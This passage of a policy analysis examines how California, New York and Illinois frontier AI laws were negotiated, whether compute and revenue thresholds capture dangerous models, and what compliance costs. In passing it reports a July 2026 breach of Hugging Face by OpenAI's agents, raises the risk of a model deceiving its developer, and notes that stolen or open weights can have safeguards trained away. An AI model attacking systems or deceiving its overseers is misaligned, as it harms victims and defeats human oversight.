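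For example, under the July version, a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish a full safety plan and undergo audits from 2030, and could have been fined for violations. Under the final version, it has to publish only the short transparency report and faces no audits or fines under the act.

The July draft required companies to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. On 5 September the legislature limited this to cases that cause death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before it hurts anyone, because a thief with full control of the weights can train away the safeguards a stolen model probably still has.

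Some late changes made the law stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people, which Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing "seems like a lot". The final law lowered the number to more than 50. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said only that "we had to pick" a number. The September text also required frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish a basic transparency report, whereas the July amendments had exempted the smallest developers.

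Mebust said the final changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet. Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said the last round of changes came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the 11 September hearing. Neither man said who had asked for which change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff, they said they were "unable to answer". Wiener said in September that he could not recall many of the details, and the Public Press reported much the same answer from him in November.

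The lower fine and simpler published documents fit the complaints in the CalChamber coalition's letters on the bill, but the higher revenue threshold does not. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the coalition objected in September to judging developers by their size at all, and quoted the working group's warning that thresholds of this kind "seem to be generally undesirable". Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the higher threshold, but the record does not show that any of them asked for it.

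On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law does this only to a small extent, by letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

Transformer also reported, citing Politico, that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties over the previous year. Two new political committees appeared that August, one funded by Meta and the other backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. The spending shows how much these companies cared about AI regulation, but not whether it changed any clause of SB 53.

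At the September hearing the vice chair, Diane Dixon, a Republican, asked how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster with no rules in place would provoke a much harsher reaction, which really could stifle innovation. Dixon voted for the bill, and the committee approved it 12–1. CalChamber's representative thanked Wiener for his changes but said the group would still oppose the bill unless he amended it further.

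The Assembly passed SB 53 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September. In the announcement from the governor's office, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", a contrast with his account of 2024. Meta called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had opposed the bill, said it would keep working with the state to prevent undue burdens on innovative companies.

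### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in the Assembly. The New York bill banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and required companies to report incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also let state officials read most of the material that companies redacted from their published safety plans.

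Hochul had not yet acted on New York's bill when the San Francisco Public Press suggested, after Newsom signed SB 53, that it might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's. She then proposed a rewrite that would bring the bill much closer to California's law, and signed the original in December 2025 after reaching an understanding with the legislature about the changes. The legislature made them in March 2026, removing the release ban and cutting the maximum fines by 90 percent.

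Hochul's request is better documented than most of the California changes, because she objected in writing that the original act was not specific enough. That objection could explain removing or clarifying a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but not cutting the fine from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific. The cut was more likely meant to match California's maximum for a first violation.

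New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and the final act lets an office write further reporting rules. California's legislature had taken similar flexibility away from its attorney general six months earlier, although New York's office cannot simply redefine who is a large developer.

The rewrite probably did not also remove an audit requirement. The California Assembly committee wrote in July 2025 that the RAISE Act required independent audits, but it was summarising another state's bill. The San Francisco Public Press compared the two bills in detail that autumn and criticised California for dropping audits, but did not mention any audit requirement in New York's bill.

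### Illinois, Utah and California in 2026

Illinois's SB 315 restored the compulsory audits that California had dropped, with a start date two years earlier than California's would have had. Both states designed the audits to check whether a company follows its own plan, and Illinois did not bring back SB 1047's requirement for a certificate before release.

In Utah, HB 286, another AI transparency bill, died after the White House called it "unfixable". Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 had asked for changes to particular clauses, but the White House opposed the whole bill, so concessions such as a lower fine or a longer deadline were unlikely to win it over.

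California's legislature returned to outside checks in 2026 and passed two bills, SB 813 on the assessment of AI systems and AB 1405 on AI auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification was voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, written by Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill, in those versions, required developers to hire an auditor. The bills addressed a problem the privacy committee had identified in July 2025, that the auditing industry was too young to meet demand, but they did not replace the audit requirement removed from SB 53.

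The table compares the versions of the bills that set duties for frontier developers.

| Bill and version | Liability for harm or limits on release | Independent audit | Threshold | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | State could sue over actual or imminent critical harm; no release if risk was unreasonable | Required | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent |
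| SB 53, with July 2025 committee amendments | None | Every year from 2030 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | $10 million |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | None | None | 10^26 operations; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | No release if risk was unreasonable | Doubtful | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | $10 million, then $30 million |
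| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | None | None | Same as signed SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, signed July 2026 | None | Every year from 2028 | Same as signed SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Which terms moved, and why

Developers gained most on liability and the rules for releasing models. No state has enacted SB 1047's penalties for harm or its ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York's bill included the ban until Hochul negotiated its removal. Fines fell by 90 percent in both California and New York. The main terms that became stricter again are audits, in Illinois, and the deadline for incident reports, which is shorter in New York and Illinois than in California. The compute threshold hardly changed, although it was the term Newsom had criticised most in 2024.

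Industry pressure is part of the explanation. Anthropic's 2024 letter is the only document that ties a named company to a specific concession, but California's committee said that the later changes to SB 53 responded to opponents. The working group's advice does not explain those changes well. The group had favoured independent checks, which the legislature removed, and had warned against revenue thresholds, one of which the legislature raised to five times its original level. Billen told the committee that the final text was closer to the group's recommendations, but that is hard to accept on either of these points.

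The governors probably mattered more than any single company. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto, after a year in which, by his account, the governor's office did not engage with him. In 2025 he negotiated with the administration before the final votes. Hochul could veto the RAISE Act if the legislature rejected her terms. The threat of a veto gave sponsors in both states good reason to give up provisions they had the votes to pass. Little is known about what the companies said to the governors in private, so it is impossible to tell from the record how far Newsom and Hochul were acting on their own judgement or passing on the industry's demands.

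## Whether compute and revenue thresholds pick out the right developers

The compute threshold barely changed over two years of negotiation, while California's revenue threshold rose fivefold. Together they reflect a judgement that only very large models need oversight, with closer oversight reserved for high-revenue companies. If that judgement is wrong, the laws will miss dangerous models or make companies with harmless ones spend money on compliance for no benefit.

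### Why legislatures chose computation and revenue

A legislature has to define which models a law covers before anyone has tested them. Training compute is a suitable measure because a developer has to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months, and can estimate the total compute before training starts. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can track companies' resource use to see which ones are scaling up, then put the regulatory burden on the large companies best able to bear it.

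Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, that roughly predict how much a model improves with more training compute. When a company keeps its training compute secret, the research group Epoch AI uses this link to estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it tested the method on models whose compute it knew. That is accurate enough to tell a huge model from a small one, but not to determine which side of the threshold a model falls on when it is close. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold, but with an error of that size the true figure could be 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it.

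A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls this perhaps the most common criticism of the compute test in SB 1047. The bill's drafters responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. The later state laws use revenue instead of training cost, and only for the heavier duties. A company that takes in more than $500 million a year can afford compliance staff, but a start-up with the same model may not be able to.

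American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve under a similar rule. A large bank is dangerous partly because of its size, since its failure can bring down other banks. But an AI company's revenue is a poor measure of risk. It is a good measure of the company's ability to pay and gives some indication of how many people use its models, but it is very little help in judging whether one of those models could help someone build a weapon.

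### Four ways to draw the line

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold in the report that shaped SB 53.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Spares companies with few resources | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | Weak guide to risk, especially as algorithms improve |
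| The model itself | Score on a test of hacking ability | Closest to the danger | Known only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Shows how many people depend on the model | Known only after release, and developers of open models may never know it |

They advise policymakers to choose the measure that fits their purpose. Testing for company size makes sense for protecting start-ups, and testing for dangerous capabilities makes sense for preventing misuse. SB 53 has both purposes, which is a reason to have two tests, although it uses compute as a stand-in for capability.

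The group warned that general tests of company size can miss important AI developers and cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. DeepSeek, for example, is small, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. SB 53 can still miss important developers, but it avoids covering large companies that only experiment with AI, because a supermarket chain with billions in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model.

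Bommasani and colleagues also concluded that compute should not be the only test, and that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find companies that might deserve closer attention. The state laws have no second stage in which an official examines a model and decides whether the law should cover its developer. The EU comes closer to this advice because a scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a risky model below the compute threshold, and the Commission can consider other evidence, such as benchmark results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

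The laws also rely on each developer to count its own compute. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law as a warning that many companies may do nothing if each decides for itself whether a law applies. This is probably less of a risk with frontier models, since so few companies can train them and a missing safety framework would be easy to notice.

### Small models that perform like large ones

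In his 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. The state laws would not cover a model built only to design viruses, for example, because a model without general output is not a foundation model and because it would probably need far less computation than the threshold. Epoch looked for publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, a level below the threshold, and found none in biology.

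Sara Hooker made a broader case against the thresholds while leading a research group at Cohere, which builds language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Hooker attributed such results to cleaner training data and better training methods, which let developers get better performance from the same amount of compute.

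These comparisons show that any fixed threshold will go out of date, because newer small models can match older large ones. They are weaker evidence that size has stopped mattering among models released at the same time, because many of the large models that lost were older or poorly trained. Parameter counts also differ from compute, since a small model trained on much more text can use as many operations as a large one. General benchmarks do not measure the ability to cause a catastrophe. Hooker's employer, Cohere, also had an interest in the question, since Aya is one of its models and it published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary of her essay for policymakers.

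Her complaint that nobody had justified choosing 10^26 over another number is harder to answer. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most supporters of SB 1047 regarded that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models become dangerous at that level of compute.

OpenAI provided a better example in September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047. It released a preview of o1 and a much smaller model, o1-mini, both trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used fewer than 10^25 operations to train its mini models. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

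OpenAI would remain a frontier developer under the state laws if any of its other models had exceeded the compute threshold. But developers must publish transparency reports only for frontier models, so even a covered company could release a small, capable model without one.

The same problem may affect a company's main product. Epoch has found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was also below the threshold, and SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for OpenAI's leading model. The estimate is too uncertain to establish this, but it undermines the assumption that a developer's most capable model is always the one it trained with the most compute.

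### Computation after training, and models that learn from other models

Reasoning models also make it harder to say what a model can do, because they usually perform better with more time. A user can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it generate a hundred answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this can sharply change a model's risks without adding any training compute. The state laws don't count the compute used to run a model. Running a model this way costs money every time, however, so this gap in the laws should matter more for a wealthy attacker than for an amateur.

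California, New York and Illinois address a related objection by counting reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations. A threshold that ignored post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, would miss more and more of what makes models capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that post-training once took about 1 percent of developers' training budgets, and that by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent.

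Compute is harder to count when one model helps to create another. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute a teacher uses to produce training data should count towards the student's total. The state laws prescribe no method of counting, so two states could give different answers.

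Including that computation might make little difference anyway. Suppose a student with 50 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which come from a teacher with one trillion active parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two:

Training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the teacher's text: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

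The total is 5 × 10^24, one-twentieth of the threshold. The student would qualify as a frontier model only if the law also counted the computation used to train the teacher. But that rule would almost certainly also cover thousands of harmless small models that learned from a large one.

Fine-tuning allows a similar shortcut. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone who can download a capable model can therefore specialise it for a dangerous task with far less computation than the compute threshold.

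Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this and still argue that the thresholds are set at roughly the right level. A student model learns from an existing teacher model, and if the teacher is a frontier model, its developer should already have assessed its capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. On this view, monitoring the largest models warns the government about dangers that could later appear in other models.

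### Open-weight models a few months behind

The warning's usefulness depends on how quickly other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

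The lag appears to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer exercises. That lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The lag is therefore short, but not clearly shrinking.

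These results measure capability, so they do not prove that any particular open model used less than 10^26 operations. In mid-2025, however, every open-weight or Chinese model with an estimate from Epoch was below that threshold, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25).

This evidence supports both sides. In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever measured in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open models followed, as defenders of the thresholds would expect. But the average lag of four months leaves very little time to act on a warning. If a developer reported in January that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, by May anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. The state could use those months to alert laboratories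 and hospitals, but the disclosure laws could not stop the second model's release.

Reporting on internal use could lengthen the warning, because companies often use a model themselves before they release it. However, the summaries that large developers send to the state may come only every three months, so a discovery made just after one summary could go unreported for most of the four-month lead.

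Open models also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. The argument that open models help defenders is more relevant to whether states should restrict those models than to whether they should require developers to assess and report risks, because defenders could still use the models under such a requirement.

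### How many models and companies the lines cover

Epoch's list of large models, last updated in mid-2025, includes only two trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch is fairly confident in its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, but calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computation available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true model counts fell within their 90 percent ranges. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead based its projections on investment in the largest training run and the number of models close to it.

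| Forecast of models above 10^26 | End of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 24 (range 12 to 38) | 81 by the end of 2028 (range 45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | 235 by 2030 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The two forecasts roughly agree for 2026, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they used separate data. They also count models worldwide, including some that might not be available in California. Epoch counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model, while the state laws require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model.

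If the trend continues, 10^26 will soon be far behind the frontier. Epoch's central scenario has the largest training run growing 4.6 times every year. Starting from Grok-3 in early 2025, the largest run two years later would use

4.6 × 10^26 × 4.6^2 ≈ 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP

or almost 100 times the threshold. The GPT-5 estimate is a reason to doubt that growth will be that steady.

The number of frontier models can grow without the number of regulated companies growing. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies were producing frontier AI. If ten companies trained all 81 of the models forecast for 2028, each would have to report on about eight, so the same companies would have more paperwork. The burden on innovation would grow more if new companies trained the additional models.

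Epoch's list shows no company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, and xAI's total includes the sales of the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. This middle category may therefore have been empty when SB 53 passed. If any companies have entered it since, they are most likely laboratories that raised billions of dollars from investors before they had much to sell. Revenue is also most misleading for these companies, because a company with no customers can still afford an enormous training run and a compliance department.

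### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid several of these problems by regulating companies based on their spending on AI research. Their sample law covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plan to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they would accept a test based on spending on computing power instead.

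Proponents of regulating the whole company mainly argue that many dangers come from how it operates. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government could use to build its own models, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Banks and insurers already face rules for the whole company, because their products change quickly and a mistake anywhere in the business can make a safe product risky.

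A company-wide rule would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model or, in SB 53's uncertain term, a "substantially modified" one. Instead of reporting on each release, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it finds, and separately on decisions likely to increase risk substantially. These reports would cover o1-mini and GPT-5 regardless of their training compute.

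The state laws are already partly company-based. The framework covers a company's security, internal governance and use of its own models, and the revenue test combines the revenue of the company and its affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such mixtures as a possible step towards a company-based law. The states did not adopt a measure of spending on AI, which would identify a well-funded laboratory with few sales more reliably than revenue does.

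Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal still does not cover dangerous models from small companies. They admit that rules for large companies would not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on possessing AI models would threaten personal liberty.

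### Dangerous models missed and harmless ones caught

The table applies the state laws and the sample $1 billion test to five invented cases.

| Case | State laws | $1 billion research test | Error under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small company distils a dangerous general model for $5 million | No duties | Not covered | Dangerous model missed |
| A small company builds a specialised model that designs viruses | No duties | Not covered | Dangerous model missed |
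| A large frontier developer releases a small but highly capable reasoning model | No transparency report on that model | Covered | Dangerous model partly missed |
| A laboratory with $40 million in revenue spends $1.5 billion on research and trains a frontier model | Lighter duties only | Covered | Dangerous model partly missed |
| In 2029, a company with $600 million in revenue spends $50 million on a model slightly above 10^26, far behind the frontier | All duties | Not covered | Harmless model caught |

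Covering a harmless model takes some of the developer's staff time, some legal fees and some of officials' attention, while missing a dangerous one could lead to deaths. This difference seems to favour a much lower threshold, but lowering it helps only if a report on a newly covered model would lead someone to prevent harm. A company that deliberately sells a weapons-design tool, for example, is unlikely to publish an honest risk assessment.

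A lower threshold would also cover many more models. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, about three times as many as will exceed 10^26. Extending only the basic report and incident reporting to their developers would cost fairly little. It would cover the larger open-weight models but still miss the distilled model in the earlier calculation.

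Ball also argued in an earlier essay, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that thresholds give companies another reason to develop methods that need less compute, which makes compute an even worse guide to capability. This effect should be small under the state laws, because most developers already gain far more from saving compute than from avoiding a report. It could still influence a company planning a training run close to the threshold.

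### How the line could change

Defenders' best answer to many of these objections is that the threshold can be changed. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute thresholds are one tool among many and should be supplemented with capability tests. They see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. If new methods let a developer get the same result from half the computation, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. This would keep the threshold closer to a fixed level of capability, but someone would have to measure how much algorithms had improved, which is difficult when developers keep their best methods secret.

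Hooker would instead let the threshold adjust automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, and would combine several measures of performance into a risk index. Kumar and Manning examined a similar threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their central forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and companies behind the frontier would no longer be covered.

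Whether a compute threshold should rise with the largest training runs depends on the risk. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2029, even if the newest models are much larger. For that risk, the threshold should correspond to a fixed level of capability, which may mean lowering the amount of compute as training methods improve. The risk of a model deceiving its developer in some new way may be greatest at the frontier, so a threshold that rises with the largest run makes more sense for that risk, and no single number can serve both purposes.

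Replacing compute thresholds with direct tests of dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for dangers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, because finding one would make them subject to the law. A compute threshold at least makes a developer responsible for looking before it knows what it will find.

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them. The department could ask developers to tell it confidentially how much compute they used to train their recent models, which would settle the uncertainty over models such as GPT-5.

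The strongest evidence that the compute threshold is too high would be if a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, by a company with no duties under the laws, showed a dangerous capability in independent tests before any frontier model did. That would contradict the claim that monitoring the largest models gives warning about the rest. In the cyber tests of 2026, the order was the opposite, with closed models coming first and open models following months later. If that lag shrank to weeks, the warning would be of little use. Evidence that the threshold is too low would be several years of reports in which most covered models, tested competently, showed no serious ability to cause a catastrophe.

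## What compliance costs and whether it slows development

The state laws now apply to perhaps ten companies, so their direct cost depends mainly on how much each company spends to comply. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of that spending for SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The best substitute is an official cost estimate for a similar federal reporting rule. The figure lobbyists quote most often, $600 billion, mostly measures something other than compliance spending.

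### What states and regulators have estimated

California estimated SB 53's cost to the state but not to developers. According to the Senate floor analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the state's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight lawyers, analysts and other staff. Another agency expected to spend $2.5 million on planning CalCompute. The Justice Department's estimate probably predates the final text, because it includes reviewing incident reports, which the legislature later assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. The bill's sponsors told legislators that the duties on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which may be true but doesn't show how much compliance would cost.

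New York will charge large developers the cost of running its new office. The act published by the New York State Senate divides the direct and indirect costs among them "in pro rata shares", but it sets no total and does not specify whether a company's share depends on its revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and ten developers paid equal shares, each would owe $600,000, or 0.12 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The university centre that will help with the state's reviews has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers, so developers may not have to pay for all of the reviews.

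Most of the remaining cost is staff time. The National Law Review advises companies to prepare a memo on whether the law covers them, an incident-reporting procedure with backup staff, and a calendar of filings. New York's current guidance gives developers 30 days after each quarter to file their summaries of internal risk. A company does much of this work once and then updates it. The largest continuing task is probably keeping evidence for every public statement about safety, because someone has to do it for each new model.

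The European Commission's 2021 cost estimates for the AI Act don't help either, because they concerned high-risk uses such as hiring software and came before the EU added duties for general-purpose models. A developer's cost of following the code of practice would also be hard to separate from its cost of complying with SB 53, since one set of safety tests can serve both.

### The closest official estimate

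In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed reporting rules for companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use, and for owners of very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would have told BIS about training runs planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions about the training, the protection of model weights and the results of adversarial safety tests. The rule never took effect because it depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

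BIS estimated that the reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across zero to 15 companies. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided those hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. With only five companies, it would have been 1,000 hours each.

The table converts these hours into dollars at two of the hourly rates Rinehart quotes for other work: $100.61, an official wage for lawyers, and $395, a market rate for a software contractor. AI safety staff may cost more.

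| Assumption | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS total, 15 companies | 333 | $33,500 | $131,500 |
| BIS total, five companies | 1,000 | $100,600 | $395,000 |
| Highest chatbot estimate | 1,140 | $114,700 | $450,300 |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first year's work under the BIS rule. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. He took these results, and similar ones for California's privacy rules, as a sign that official projections may be too optimistic, though he admitted that all the estimates were "heroic". The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence because the chatbots had no records of how long the work took.

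The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told BIS that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. The trade groups stood to gain from a high estimate, but they were right to doubt the official one. Rinehart reports that Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018. It found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on an analyst's judgement for these estimates and seldom check it afterwards.

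The BIS estimate also covers different work from SB 53. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, but SB 53 requires companies to publish documents that customers, rivals and opposing lawyers can read, so legal review should take longer. SB 53 also requires an internal whistleblower channel. But it does not let the state send a company an open-ended list of questions every quarter, and a developer can meet its reporting duty with a system card it would have written anyway.

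If these figures are roughly right, reporting costs a large developer between tens of thousands of dollars and about $1 million a year. A generous allowance for legal review, record-keeping and New York's fees might bring the total to $5 million. That is 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.05 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. The Illinois audit could add substantially to the total from 2028, but the amount won't be known until auditors quote prices. Companies will also have to pay for any required safety tests they would otherwise have skipped, though the law's supporters want more of this testing.

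Some estimates of the cost of AI legislation are much larger because they are for laws that cover many more companies. Rinehart's biggest totals come from California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. The state expected a first risk assessment to take 120 hours and cost $6,768, a trivial amount for most AI developers. But if all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law had to do one, the total for the first year would be about $354 million. The frontier laws are likely to cost the economy much less than this, although the cost to each company is likely to be higher.

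### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that if Congress overrode state AI laws, the federal government would save $39 billion on contracts and collect $561 billion more in tax revenue by 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

For the contracts, CCIA starts with the $126 billion a year that the government pays consultants, accountants, lawyers and other professional firms, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. Its own survey found that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. It then supposes that a single national rulebook would raise these firms' use of AI by 20 percent. The saving is

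15% × 20% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The 20 percent is an assumption, and CCIA cites no evidence for it.

CCIA's tax calculation starts with a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year alone. CCIA assumes the gain builds up gradually over ten years, adds up the extra output, and multiplies the total by 17.3 percent, the share of output that usually goes to federal taxes. This gives $561 billion in tax revenue.

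The main flaw is that CCIA credits this entire gain to preemption. The forecast it quotes is for the effect of AI, but CCIA's table labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with a baseline that has no AI gain added. In effect, CCIA assumes that if state laws stay in force, AI will add nothing to the economy by 2035 beyond what the baseline already contains. CCIA justifies this by arguing that state laws would delay most of the benefits beyond the ten-year period.

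Even CCIA's own assumption that preemption raises the use of AI by 20 percent implies a much smaller number. If use rises from 100 to 120, preemption is responsible for 20 of the 120, or one-sixth. One-sixth of $561 billion is about $94 billion, assuming that the economic gain is proportional to use. CCIA calls its total conservative because it chose the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic effect. That choice is cautious about how much AI will help the economy, but it does not justify the share CCIA credits to preemption.

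The figure has also changed a great deal without new evidence about state laws. Six months earlier, in May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at up to $269 billion. The estimated saving on contracts then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA assumed a smaller productivity gain, while the extra tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The May version assumed that AI would add a constant $120 billion to output every year, while the November version assumed a gain that grows each year. The later method makes more sense for a technology that spreads gradually, but the change shows how much the total depends on the forecast.

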